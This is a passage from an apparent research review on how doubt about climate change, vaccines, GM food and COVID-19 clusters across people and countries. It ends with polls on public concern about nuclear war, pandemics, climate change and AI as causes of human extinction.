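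Conservatism was the best predictor of doubt about climate change, with a standardised weight of 0.27 in the national survey. Its effect barely changed when the analysis included faith in science, so general distrust of science did not explain it. Doubt about vaccines was instead associated with religiosity and with moral concern about purity, meaning disapproval of things that seem unnatural or degrading. Doubt about GM food was associated with low faith in science and low scores on a test of scientific facts. A Dutch study, *Spiritual skepticism?*, found that conservatism was only modestly associated with climate scepticism and that spirituality, rather than religiosity, was the most consistent predictor of rejecting science.

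Rutjens, Sengupta and colleagues, in *Science Skepticism Across 24 Countries*, extended the comparison to 5,973 people. With other characteristics held constant, respondents at the conservative end of a ten-point political scale scored about 1.3 points out of 7 higher on climate scepticism than those at the liberal end, and about 0.4 points higher on vaccine scepticism. Respondents with eight correct answers on a science test scored about 1.6 points lower on scepticism about GM food than those with none. These figures are rough because the survey used one statement per topic and almost two-thirds of respondents were men. The American sample was the third least sceptical about climate change of the 24, which suggests it was not typical of the country.

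Members of the same research group have since looked for a predictor that works on every topic. Većkalov, Zarzeczna and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological Distance to Science as a Predictor of Science Skepticism Across Domains*, propose that people reject findings more readily when science feels remote from their lives. Their 16-item scale covers four kinds of distance:

- **Social:** scientists seem very different from oneself.
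- **Spatial:** science plays little part in one's local area.
- **Temporal:** scientists mostly work on problems of the distant future.
- **Hypothetical:** science seems unreliable or of little practical use.

In a British sample of 286 people, the scale explained at least 6% of the variance in scepticism about each of four topics (climate change, vaccines, GM food and evolution) beyond what known predictors explained. Hypothetical distance predicted scepticism on all four. But that part of the scale includes statements such as "Science provides accurate information about the world we live in", and people who disagree with that can be expected to doubt particular findings too. It therefore comes close to measuring trust in science. It would also create very little clustering of scepticism across topics by itself, as would a worldview with similar explanatory power.

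Rejection of climate science and rejection of vaccines may overlap more among the most distrustful people. *There is not one public*, a study of American audiences, describes a conservative group with little trust in scientists that gave less support to both environmental action and vaccination. But *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments* identified climate sceptics who were enthusiastic about vaccines.

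### How American the pattern is

In spring 2016, researchers surveyed 5,323 people in 25 countries to see how climate scepticism correlated with five measures: belief in four conspiracy theories, individualism, support for hierarchy, and where people placed themselves on left–right and liberal–conservative scales. The United States had the highest correlation on every measure and was the only country where all five were statistically significant. Australia came next, with three significant correlations. About three-quarters of the correlations across all countries were not significant.

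A non-significant result for one country is weak evidence that conservatism has no effect there, because only about 160 people per country remained after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check. That is too few to detect correlations much below 0.15, so conservatism may have a small effect in many countries. The American effect was still significantly larger than the average of the other 24 countries on every measure, so the weights for climate science in the 2012 survey probably exaggerate the role of ideology outside the United States.

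The links with ideology were stronger in countries that emit more carbon per person. One explanation is that industries and consumers in these countries have more to lose from climate policy, so campaigns to cast doubt on climate science get more funding and find a more receptive audience. On this account, conservatives reject climate science mainly where leaders and interest groups encourage them to, and this encouragement matters more than conservative values themselves.

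Conspiracist thinking does not always lead people to reject climate science. Boncu, Prundeanu and colleagues (2022), in *Believing in or Denying Climate Change for Questionable Reasons*, surveyed 842 young Romanians, mostly students. Those who suspected that governments secretly harm their own citizens or that powerful groups suppress information were more likely to accept climate change. Those who believed in plots against personal wellbeing, such as secret mind control, were less likely to accept it. *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* distinguishes theories popular among people who deny human-caused warming from theories popular among those who accept it. Belief in one kind was unrelated to belief in the other (a correlation of −0.03), but people who believed more conspiracy theories in general were more likely to believe either kind.

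### Rejecting a finding and dismissing a danger

Rejecting a scientific finding does not always mean dismissing a catastrophic risk. Someone who rejects climate science usually thinks there is little to fear, but someone who rejects the science on vaccines or GM food believes in a danger that most scientists consider negligible. The 2012 survey included the statement that altering the genes of food is dangerous "because there are so many unknowns", and people could make the same argument about AI.

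Rutjens and colleagues analysed a national survey that asked how dangerous global warming and gene-modified crops were for the environment, with the same five answers for both. They counted people as climate sceptics if they thought warming was harmless, but as sceptics about genetic modification if they thought the crops were dangerous.

Scoring the 2012 survey by whether people dismiss a danger therefore changes the sign of some correlations. People who doubted climate science were slightly more likely to see vaccines as dangerous, so the correlation between dismissing climate change and dismissing the dangers of vaccines is −0.13. It would be positive if the general risk sensitivity that Sjöberg proposed governed both attitudes. The test is imperfect because most of the climate statements were about causes, not about how worried people were. The vaccine statements were not about the diseases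 themselves, so they cannot show whether people who doubt vaccines dismiss pandemics.

Alarm about GM food is also too common for general distrust of science to explain it. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that most people in most countries trusted scientists. Yet in the 24-country study, scepticism about GM food averaged 4.57 out of 7, compared with 2.45 for climate change and 1.86 for vaccines.

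Scepticism depends more on whom people suspect of influencing the scientists. Rutjens and colleagues asked respondents in the 24 countries whether governments corrupt science and, separately, whether companies do. The table shows how much scepticism about each topic, measured on a seven-point scale, rose or fell with each one-point increase in suspicion.

| Suspected of corrupting science | Climate change | Vaccines | GM food |
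|---|---|---|---|
| Government | +0.10 | +0.04 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Companies | −0.08 | +0.05 | +0.13 |

People who were suspicious of companies were less sceptical about climate change and more sceptical about vaccines and GM food, so they saw more danger in all three. A plausible reason is that oil companies gain when the public doubts climate science, while drug and seed companies gain when the public trusts their products. People who were suspicious of government saw less danger in climate change and slightly more in vaccines, two subjects on which governments ask people to accept scientific advice. The effects are small, but they show how the same distrustful person can dismiss climate change and be alarmist about vaccines.

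### Distrust and AI

Like GM food, AI is a new technology that large companies sell, and as with climate change, prominent scientists warn about it. The figures on corporate influence suggest that people who distrust companies will see more danger in AI. But AI companies, unlike seed companies, also warn the public about their own products, and people who distrust the companies may doubt those warnings too. A survey would need to ask separately whether people believe the companies' assurances and whether they believe their warnings to show which response is more common.

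Distrust of experts is just as hard to interpret, because AI researchers disagree with one another in public. People may dismiss the risk or fear it, depending on whether they distrust the experts who warn or those who reassure. Conspiracist thinking could likewise lead one person to believe that companies are hiding dangerous systems and another to believe that talk of extinction is a plot to win favourable regulation. These opposite reactions could cancel out in a survey average.

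The finding that better-informed people worry less about GM food may not apply to AI. Scientists broadly agree that approved GM foods are safe to eat, so learning more tends to reassure people. There is no such agreement about the risk of extinction from AI, so learning more could make people more or less worried.

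## Climate change and COVID-19 judged by the same people

By the time researchers compared views on vaccines and GM food with views on climate change, people had had years to pick up the opinions of their party or friends. But hardly anyone had a view of COVID-19 in January 2020, so researchers could see whether people who had long dismissed climate change would dismiss the disease as well. Most researchers, however, asked about the vaccine rather than the disease.

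### Overlap in eight countries

Clulow and Reiner used surveys that the polling firm Ipsos Mori conducted on 22 February 2021 with about 2,000 adults in each of eight countries. By then, most of the countries had been through a first wave of infection and were beginning to vaccinate. The samples in the emerging economies came from cities, so they may not represent rural people.

The definitions were deliberately strict. People counted as dismissing climate change only if they called it "not a threat" to their country, and as refusing the vaccine only if they chose the last point on a seven-point scale, "would definitely not take it". On this basis, 14% of Americans and 9% of Australians dismissed climate change, compared with under 5% in each of the other countries. About 19% of South Africans and 10% of Americans refused the vaccine. Only 203 people across all eight countries did both, or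 1.4% of those with complete answers.

This overlap is small, but both positions are rare, so chance alone would produce an even smaller one. *How to distinguish climate sceptics, antivaxxers, and perpetual sceptics* reports how each view correlates with economic priorities (for example, dismissing climate change with putting the economy completely ahead of the climate), but not how the two views correlate with each other. That correlation can be calculated from the counts in the paper's supplement. Of 2,000 Americans, 285 dismissed climate change and 203 refused the vaccine. If the two were unrelated, about 29 people (0.1425 × 0.1015 × 2,000) would have done both, but 80 did.

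| Country | Saw no climate threat | Would definitely refuse the vaccine | Both (people) | Chance overlap (people) | Correlation (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.3% | 10.2% | 80 | 29 | 0.24 |
| Brazil | 4.8% | 4.8% | 23 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Australia | 9.5% | 6.1% | 34 | 12 | 0.16 |
| South Africa | 4.1% | 19.2% | 37 | 16 | 0.14 |
| Japan | 4.8% | 3.1% | 12 | 3 | 0.12 |
| United Kingdom | 4.5% | 3.1% | 11 | 3 | 0.11 |
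| China | 4.2% | 0.6% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| India | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4 | 3 | 0.01 |

Summed across the countries, 203 people both dismissed climate change and refused the vaccine, nearly three times the roughly 70 expected by chance. The two positions tend to occur together, except in India and perhaps China, where only a dozen people refused the vaccine. But the link is weak, since four in five of those who dismissed climate change did not refuse the vaccine. Even in the United States, 72% of them did not.

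Some of the excess may also come from response style. The excess is 18 people out of 2,000 in Brazil and eight or nine in Japan and the United Kingdom, so a few respondents who ticked the most extreme option on every question would be enough to produce it. The American excess of 51 people is harder to explain this way.

### Distrust of scientists

Clulow and Reiner conclude that distrust of scientists predicts dismissing climate change alone, or refusing the COVID-19 vaccine alone, better than it predicts doing both. Respondents rated their trust in university scientists from 1 to 7. With other traits held constant, each extra point of trust was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in the probability of dismissing only climate change, and a similar fall in the probability of refusing only the vaccine. The probability of doing both fell by 0.15 points. The researchers infer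 that people who reject both warnings have a general "sceptic mindset", and that building trust in scientists would do little to change their minds.

This comparison is misleading because few people take both positions, and someone with a 1% chance of doing so cannot lose more than one percentage point. The supplement reports the same regression in odds, which allow a fairer comparison. Each extra point of trust was associated with 43% lower odds of taking both positions, 27% lower odds of dismissing only climate change and 22% lower odds of refusing only the vaccine. By this measure, distrust of scientists is most strongly linked to rejecting both warnings. The researchers found the same pattern in two of their checks, a model that grouped respondents by country and an analysis with looser definitions, in which trust predicted rejecting both warnings two to three times as strongly as rejecting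 only one.

The average scores of the four groups also show more distrust among people who rejected both warnings. Scores in the first three rows can range from 0 (complete trust) to 6 (no trust), and those in the last row from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

| | Neither position | Only refused the vaccine | Only dismissed climate change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of university scientists | 1.90 | 2.56 | 3.07 | 3.94 |
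| Distrust of television news | 2.84 | 3.74 | 3.76 | 5.07 |
| Distrust of national government | 3.21 | 4.06 | 3.48 | 4.41 |
| Left–right position | 5.44 | 5.98 | 7.06 | 7.45 |

People who both refused the vaccine and dismissed climate change scored close to what you get by adding the differences for each position alone. On distrust of scientists, people who took neither position scored 1.90. Those who refused only the vaccine scored 0.66 points higher, and those who dismissed only climate change scored 1.17 higher. Adding both differences to 1.90 gives 3.73, close to the 3.94 scored by people who took both positions. The same sum comes within about 0.4 points on the other three rows. The averages would look roughly like this if distrust and right-wing views each made people a little more likely to take either position, even with no separate mindset involved.

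But distrust of scientists explains only part of the overlap. In the American sample, the published correlations imply that distrust correlates at most at about 0.43 with dismissing climate change and 0.25 with refusing the vaccine. Correlations of that size would by themselves produce a correlation of about 0.11 between the two positions, less than half the 0.24 observed. The survey may understate the role of distrust, though, because it asked about scientists as a source of information on energy and the environment, not on medicine.

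### Australians who dismissed climate change and wanted the vaccine

In *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments*, Lucy Richardson, Jagadish Thaker and David Holmes studied the same overlap by sorting 1,054 Australians into groups based on their answers about each subject. They used four questions about worry, expected harm and personal importance to form six climate groups, from Alarmed to Dismissive. They used questions about the vaccine, social pressure and people's own intentions to form five vaccine groups, from Enthusiasts to Sceptics.

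Among the 62 people in the Dismissive group, the most common vaccine group was the Enthusiasts.

| Vaccine group | Dismissive on climate change | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 22 | 17 |
| Supporters | 18 | 16 |
| Socials (willing, mainly to protect others) | 6 | 13 |
| Hesitant | 4 | 9 |
| Sceptics | 12 | 6 |

About 65% of the Dismissive were vaccine Enthusiasts or Supporters, compared with 54% of the whole sample. They were also about twice as likely to be vaccine Sceptics as chance would predict. The overlap disappears if the Hesitant also count as refusers, because 16 of the 62 Dismissive were Sceptics or Hesitant, the number expected by chance. People who dismissed climate change were over-represented at both ends of the vaccine scale and under-represented in the middle, so they seem to have held firmer opinions than other Australians, though not always negative ones.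 The details are uncertain because the group had only 62 people.

Age and sex help to explain why so few people rejected both climate change and the vaccine. The Australians most doubtful about climate change were mostly men and older than average. The vaccine Enthusiasts were too, with 71% men and more than three-quarters aged 50 or over, while 75% of the Hesitant were women. Older people were in more danger from the virus, so they had a stronger reason to accept the vaccine than to change their minds about the climate. All twelve people who were both Dismissive and vaccine Sceptics were men.

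Politics explained little of the link between the two attitudes. More conservative Australians tended to be more sceptical of both climate change and the vaccine, but the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.15. If political identity were the only link, the two attitudes would correlate at about 0.03. Among conservatives alone, Richardson and her colleagues found no significant relationship between climate group and vaccine group.

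### Trump support in the United States

Views on the two subjects are more closely linked in American politics. *Trumpism, climate and COVID* (Hamilton, 2024) analysed a survey of 1,134 American adults from the summer and early autumn of 2021. About 29% rejected the finding that humans are the main cause of climate change, and 22% did not plan to be vaccinated. Only 9% did both, but about 6% would be expected to if the two were unrelated. Nearly a third of those who rejected the climate finding did not plan to be vaccinated, compared with fewer than a fifth of everyone else.

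Hamilton tested whether support for Donald Trump underlies rejection of both climate science and the COVID-19 vaccine. In the model, traits such as party, ideology, race and religion influence approval of Trump, which then influences views on climate and the vaccine. A trait's indirect effect is approximately the product of the coefficients for these two steps. Among people with politically mixed friends, party had almost no direct link with rejecting climate science (a coefficient of 0.04). Its indirect link through approval of Trump was larger, about 0.18 (0.99 × 0.18), because Republicans were more likely to approve of Trump and those who approved were more likely to reject the science.

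Trump approval is therefore a shared predictor. Among people alike in party, ideology, education and the other traits in the model, those who strongly approved of Trump had about three times the odds of rejecting human-caused climate change, and about 1.8 times the odds of refusing the vaccine, as those who strongly disapproved. These figures come from a single survey, so they cannot show whether people took their views from Trump or liked Trump because they already held those views.

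Other traits were related differently to the two attitudes, as in Australia. Each additional decade of age was associated with about 20% higher odds of rejecting climate science and about 20% lower odds of refusing the vaccine. Women had 1.7 times men's odds of refusing the vaccine but did not differ from men on climate. Lower income also predicted vaccine refusal but not climate views. Openness to the claims that the Earth is flat or that NASA faked the Moon landings was directly linked to vaccine refusal but not to climate views. Similarly, in the 2012 survey by Lewandowsky and colleagues, conspiracist thinking predicted views on vaccines more strongly than views on climate.

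People also seem to have learned their positions from others on their own political side. Among people whose friends had mixed or different politics, Democrats and Republicans who were otherwise alike differed by only about one percentage point on either subject. Among people with mostly same-party friends, the partisan gap was 17 points on the vaccine and 20 on climate change. Moderates with a college education were less likely to reject climate science than moderates with a high-school education (19% versus 35%), but among extreme conservatives education made almost no difference (43% versus 41%).

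### Distrust before the first wave

By mid-2021 Americans had heard more than a year of political argument about the pandemic. Priniski and Holyoak (2022), in *A darkening spring*, measured opinion much earlier. On 13 March 2020, before the first wave of cases, they surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 628 who passed attention checks. They repeated the survey in April and May with 1,610 people. Participants rated on seven-point scales how serious they thought the disease was and how much they trusted politicians, medical organisations and others.

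Conservatives took COVID-19 less seriously than liberals. But once the analysis included people's other beliefs, distrust predicted how serious they thought the disease was, and political position no longer did (its coefficient was 0.02 in March and −0.02 in the spring, both indistinguishable from zero).

| Belief | March 2020 | April–May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of Democratic politicians | −0.61 | −0.41 |
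| Fear of a COVID-19 vaccine | −0.17 | −0.23 |
| Distrust of medical organisations | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| Wish to reopen the economy | not asked | −0.26 |
| Foreign threat | +0.10 | 0.00 |

A negative coefficient means that people who held the belief more strongly thought the disease was less serious. Within weeks, distrust of Democrats became a weaker predictor and distrust of medicine a stronger one. The wish to reopen the economy, which the March survey had not covered, also became an important predictor.

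Priniski and Holyoak conclude that distrust of Democratic politicians and distrust of medical science accounted for the ideological difference. Political distrust explains less than it seems to, because the scale included the statement "Some politicians are making a big deal out of COVID-19 for political gain." Anyone who agrees with that is partly saying that the disease is less serious than politicians claim, so a strong link with the severity ratings is almost built in. The finding on distrust of medicine is weaker but more informative, because a person can distrust medical organisations and still fear a virus.

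People who scored higher on the foreign-threat scale, which included support for stopping immigration, tended to be more conservative and to take the disease more seriously in March. This fits cultural theory's prediction that people attend to the dangers that suit their outlook, and shows that conservatives had a reason to fear the disease as well as reasons to dismiss it. Priniski and Holyoak compare COVID-19 scepticism with climate denial but did not ask about the climate, so their surveys show only that distrust can influence whether people dismiss a new risk.

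### Worldviews and trust

Other American researchers tested whether worldviews predicted reactions to the virus as they had for pollution and nuclear power. Wolsko and Marino (2025), in *Integrating sociocultural theories to inform public health response*, surveyed 1,025 unvaccinated American adults. Individualism had more influence than any other measure they compared, including moral values and political orientation. More individualistic people perceived less risk and were less likely to expect to get vaccinated. Yilang Peng analyzed two surveys and found that libertarians and people opposed to equality were more likely to disregard the risks of COVID-19, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Which political ideologies make people more likely to dismiss the risk* (2022). Both outlooks are close to the individualist and hierarchical worldviews associated with dismissing environmental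 risks.

Worldviews might affect how people see risks through trust, if individualists listen less to the officials and scientists who issue warnings. Cheng, Taber and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *The associations of cultural worldviews, political orientation, and trust*, surveying two online panels of American adults at three points in the pandemic. They used path analysis, which traces indirect links as Hamilton's model does, to examine whether trust in information sources linked individualism, hierarchy and political orientation to people's worry about the disease and their beliefs about its likelihood and severity.

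Trust also seems to change how much ideology matters. *Why Do U.S. Conservatives Take Fewer COVID-19 Precautions?* (Helweg-Larsen, Peterson and DiMuccio, 2023) found that liberals and conservatives who trusted the government differed less in worry, perceived risk and precautions. It also found that conservatives' lower worry explained why they took fewer precautions, but their lower perceived risk did not.

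### Refusing a vaccine and dismissing a disease

The surveys used to count people who rejected warnings about both climate change and COVID-19 all measured vaccine refusal, which is an imperfect sign of dismissing the disease. Priniski and Holyoak found that people who feared a COVID-19 vaccine tended to think the disease less serious, but the link was moderate, and general doubts about whether vaccines work were unrelated to perceived severity (−0.05). Women usually see more danger in hazards than men do, yet they were more likely than men to refuse the vaccine in Hamilton's survey and to hesitate over it in Australia. In Clulow and Reiner's survey, people who found it hard to live on their income were more likely to refuse the vaccine but no more likely to dismiss climate change. Many refusers probably took the disease seriously but were worried about the vaccine or had little contact with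 doctors.

Clulow and Reiner also asked two questions that did not involve vaccines. Respondents placed themselves on one scale between prioritizing economic growth and protecting the climate, and on another between prioritizing economic growth and protecting the public from COVID-19. Across the eight countries, 469 people gave the economy complete priority on both scales, about five times the 95 expected by chance. The correlation between the two answers ranged from 0.28 in China to 0.53 in India, far above the figures for vaccine refusal.

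The American results show how much the measure matters.

| Survey and positions | Climate position | COVID-19 position | Both | Chance overlap | Correlation (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clulow and Reiner: economy has complete priority over each risk | 10.4% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.45 |
| Clulow and Reiner: no climate threat, definitely refuse the vaccine | 14.3% | 10.2% | 4.0% | 1.4% | 0.24 |
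| Hamilton: climate change not mainly human-caused, no plan to be vaccinated | 29% | 22% | 9% | 6% | 0.14 |

The matched economic questions probably exaggerate the overlap, because people may answer questions with the same format alike, whatever the content. The results from India suggest that this happened, since the correlation there was 0.53 for the economic questions and 0.01 for the others. Vaccine refusal probably understates the overlap, for the reasons above. Hamilton's looser definitions gave the weakest clustering. The climate question in that survey also counted people who accept that the climate is changing but blame nature, some of whom may think the change is dangerous.

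In November and December 2020, Poortinga, Latter and Wang avoided the vaccine problem by asking 1,518 people in Britain closely matched questions about both risks (*Comparing coronavirus (COVID-19) and climate change perceptions*, 2022). Each person rated from 0 to 10 how much responsibility they personally had, and how much the government had, to stop the virus from spreading and climate change from worsening. About 40% of the variance in these four ratings came from differences between people, so two ratings by the same person correlated at roughly 0.4 on average. That average includes pairs of ratings about the same risk, and some people's tendency to give high or low ratings whatever the question may have raised it.

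In the British survey, political orientation predicted felt responsibility weakly, and equally for both risks. People one standard deviation further to the right rated their personal responsibility about an eighth of a point lower. Age was again related differently to the two risks, as each extra ten years went with about a fifth of a point more personal responsibility for stopping the virus but almost no more for climate change.

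### Whether COVID-19 crowded out climate concern

Climate concern barely changed in the British panel that Evensen and colleagues questioned before and during the pandemic. If fear of the virus had displaced worry about the climate, some people would have seemed to dismiss climate change only because they were preoccupied, and surveys from the pandemic would understate the usual overlap between the people who dismiss each risk. Belief in climate change rose slightly. Agreement that human influence on the climate is exaggerated fell by 0.13 points, and agreement that the evidence is unreliable fell by 0.11. A third of the original respondents did not take part again in 2020, so the panel may have lost some of the least interested people.

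Evensen and colleagues also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the United Kingdom, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% climate change. For the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19, even though the UK was still under a fairly strict lockdown. More liberal respondents were more likely to choose climate change. We can learn little from these answers about whether the same people dismiss both risks, because respondents who dismissed both and respondents who feared both all had to choose one or say neither.

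Studies elsewhere mostly agree. *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change* followed CEOs in China, whose average score on nine questions about climate risk rose from 3.57 out of 5 before the outbreak to 4.03 after COVID-19 became a pandemic. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that worry about climate change and media attention to it fell during the pandemic. The results may differ partly because the studies used different measures. The British panel's beliefs, for example, held steady while people tweeted about the climate much less.

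People who worried about one risk also tended to be concerned about the other. In the British survey by Poortinga and colleagues, people who worried more about climate change felt more personally responsible for stopping the virus, by about a third of a point for each point of worry, after allowing for their worry about the virus. The reverse link was weaker, at about a tenth of a point. In the United States, Bostrom and colleagues also found a positive correlation between support for pandemic research and support for climate research. But respondents ticked every policy they supported from one list, so differences in how readily people tick boxes may have inflated the correlation.

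### Countries and their leaders

The overlap differed between countries even when the questions were identical, and a likely reason is what political leaders said about the virus. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* used the same measures in all three countries. Conservatives took the virus less seriously than liberals did in the United States and Canada, but not in the United Kingdom, where a Conservative government imposed the lockdowns.

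In Clulow and Reiner's data, the overlap between rejecting climate warnings and rejecting COVID-19 warnings was strongest in Brazil and the United States, where presidents had played down the virus. In Brazil, people who trusted the national government were slightly more likely to reject both warnings (a correlation of 0.11). The president at the time, Jair Bolsonaro, had belittled the disease and cast doubt on vaccines. In the United States, where Joe Biden had replaced Donald Trump a month before the survey, people who trusted the government were less likely to reject both (−0.17). General distrust of institutions cannot explain these opposite results. As with nuclear power and climate change, the effect of trust seems to depend on whether the trusted institution is giving the warning.

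Changes over time also suggest that Trump's supporters followed his lead. In Hamilton's account, Trump turned against the Centers for Disease Control, the main American public health agency, within a few months in 2020. Republicans' trust in the agency fell so abruptly that Hamilton and Thomas Safford concluded in an earlier study that only Trump's changing statements could explain it. After leaving office, Trump also went from promoting vaccine development to opposing vaccines, and his supporters echoed the change.

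Scepticism about science also had effects that did not follow party lines. According to a summary by Indiana CTSI, a medical research institute, researchers using mobile-phone data found that Americans ignored social-distancing advice more often in counties where more people doubted human-caused climate change, whichever party the county leaned towards. Because the researchers compared counties, their finding does not prove that the doubters themselves ignored the advice. Being personally affected by the pandemic may also weaken party differences. *Personal hardship narrows the partisan gap in COVID-19 and climate change responses* reports a smaller gap among Americans who said they had been affected, though data that followed people over time did not show a consistent effect.

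Distrust can also spread to subjects on which leaders have said nothing. In a 2023 survey of 2,200 Americans by Matt Motta and colleagues, many dog owners had doubts about vaccinating their pets against rabies, and 37% of respondents thought that vaccination might give pets autism. Hamilton reanalysed the data and found such doubts among 60% of Trump voters and 33% of Biden voters. People's votes predicted these doubts better than their party, age, education or religion. Trump had not taken a position on rabies vaccines, so his supporters had probably carried over their suspicion of vaccines for people.

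## Surveys that cover nuclear war, climate, pandemics and AI together

Surveys that ask the same people about climate change and COVID-19 leave out nuclear war and AI, but pollsters have covered all four, usually in lists of things that might wipe out humanity. In April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens how concerned they were that each of nine causes would end the human race.

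| Possible cause | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

One in ten people were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, and 17% were not that concerned about any of them. If the nine answers were unrelated, chance overlap would be:

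all nine: 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.53 × 0.52 × 0.46 × 0.42 × 0.37 × 0.31 × 0.25 ≈ 0.07%

none: 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.47 × 0.48 × 0.54 × 0.58 × 0.63 × 0.69 × 0.75 ≈ 0.27%

A sample of 1,000 should therefore have contained about one person concerned about everything and three concerned about nothing, but it contained roughly 100 of the first group and 170 of the second.

At least 17% of respondents were unconcerned about nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI, because that share was unconcerned about all nine causes. If lack of concern about each of the four risks were independent, the share would be 0.34 × 0.47 × 0.48 × 0.54, or about 4%. Lack of concern therefore clusters, with an overlap at least four times what chance would produce.

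The 17% make up half of the 34% unconcerned about nuclear weapons, about a third of the 48% unconcerned about climate change, and slightly less than a third of the 54% unconcerned about AI. So about two in three of those unconcerned about extinction by AI were concerned about something else on the list.

### Uniform answers and prompted concern

Response style could produce much of this overlap. Suppose that 10% of respondents ticked "concerned" for every cause and 17% ticked it for none, without much thought, while the other 73% judged each cause separately. This sample would reproduce all of YouGov's published figures, and the correlation between any two of the four main risks would be about 0.3, even though nobody in it had a general attitude to catastrophe. A sample of sincere people, some anxious and some calm, could produce the same totals. Response times would help to tell the two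 apart.

Some of the causes also overlap, since most people who imagine a world war ending humanity probably imagine nuclear weapons doing it. But leaving out world war raises the expected shares only to 0.1% for all the causes and 0.8% for none, still far below what YouGov found.

A screening question makes the 17% harder to interpret. YouGov first asked how likely a cause was to end humanity, and people who called it impossible were not asked how concerned they were. This meant that the 10% who thought AI could not end humanity didn't have to answer a question that assumed it could. But it also gave impatient respondents a reason to choose "impossible", because that shortened the questionnaire.

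Naming specific causes had a larger effect. Before naming any, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Yet 83% expressed concern about at least one of the nine causes, so at least 40% expressed concern only when asked about a specific cause. YouGov describes this as the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. When asked about nuclear weapons ending humanity, many respondents may simply have answered whether they find nuclear weapons frightening.

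Questions about extinction also miss some concern, because a person can take a risk very seriously without expecting it to kill everyone. When YouGov surveyed 1,126 Americans about the climate in December 2025, a quarter thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction, while 56% expected it to lead to the loss of cities and 58% expected it to seriously damage the global economy. Polls about extinction therefore put many people who fear a catastrophe in the same group as people who dismiss the risk.

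### How party divides the four risks

Only newer polls show how the two American parties differ on each risk, and their samples and questions differ. The Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of global threats differ by party, age* (2025) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults that covered climate change and infectious disease. YouGov asked about nuclear war that autumn. Another YouGov survey, of 2,177 people, began in February 2026 and asked about technology in general rather than AI. In the table, a positive gap means Democrats were more worried.

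| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is a major threat to the US | 78% | 24% | +54 |
| The spread of infectious diseases is a major threat to the US | | | +26 |
| The US is likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years | 57% | 37% | +20 |
| Concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war | 77% | 58% | +19 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |

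The party gaps all run in the same direction, so party predicts dismissal of all four risks, but only weakly for everything except climate change. If the public consisted of two equal-sized parties that differed by these amounts, and party were the only link between the concerns, climate concern would have a correlation of about 0.11 with expecting nuclear war, 0.14 with concern about infectious disease and 0.05 with fear of technology. Expecting nuclear war and fearing technology would be almost unrelated, at 0.02. Even if response style accounts for much of the overlap in the 2023 poll, party could hardly explain the rest.

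Republicans are more worried than Democrats about some risks. In the Pew Research Center survey, 69% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called terrorism a major threat. In the survey on technology, 75% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were concerned about its effect on moral values, while 39% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats were concerned about its effect on the environment. This is close to what cultural theory predicts, which is that both sides worry about the same hazard for reasons that suit each side.

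The partisan gap also depends on the kind of question. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens to pick the most likely causes of human extinction, up to a maximum of three.

| Cause picked | All | Democrats | Republicans | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 56% | 55% | 61% | 56% |
| Climate change | 34% | 56% | 12% | 49% | 26% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 35% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
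| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% | 18% | 21% | 11% |

Here the parties agree about nuclear war, although they differed by 20 points when YouGov asked how likely it was. The August question asked people to compare causes of extinction, so a Republican who thinks extinction extremely unlikely can still name nuclear war as the most likely cause. Picking from a list removes differences in how worried people are overall, and those differences are needed to study clustering.

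The limit of three picks also affects the results for AI. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to pick AI, yet more likely to be concerned about a technology ending humanity. A Democrat who picks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic has no pick left for AI, while a Republican who picks nuclear war and a pandemic but not climate change still has one. People may also think of different things when asked about technology than when asked about AI.

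Party averages on climate change can move quickly. Between May and December 2025, the share of Republicans who thought climate change was likely to seriously damage the global economy fell from 48% to 29%, and the share who expected it to lead to the loss of cities fell from 44% to 31%. Outright dismissers are easier to identify in Pew's survey, where 19% of Americans said climate change was not a threat to the country, including 42% of conservatives, 9% of moderates and 2% of liberals. The median across the 16 high-income countries surveyed was 9%.

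### Nuclear war

Worldview researchers mostly asked about nuclear power, and researchers on science rejection have no reason to ask about nuclear war, since it involves no disputed scientific finding, so the remaining evidence comes from polls. YouGov asked 1,148 US adult citizens about nuclear weapons between 30 October and 2 November 2025. Some 46% thought it likely that the United States would get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 37% thought it unlikely. In the same poll, 44% expected terrorists or criminals to use a nuclear weapon in the country in that time.

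People can dismiss nuclear war in several ways, and the poll distinguishes lack of concern from thinking it unlikely. Fifty-eight per cent of Republicans were concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war, but only 37% thought the country likely to get into one. So at least 21% of Republicans were concerned about a war they did not call likely. A survey that counts a low probability estimate as dismissal would misclassify them.

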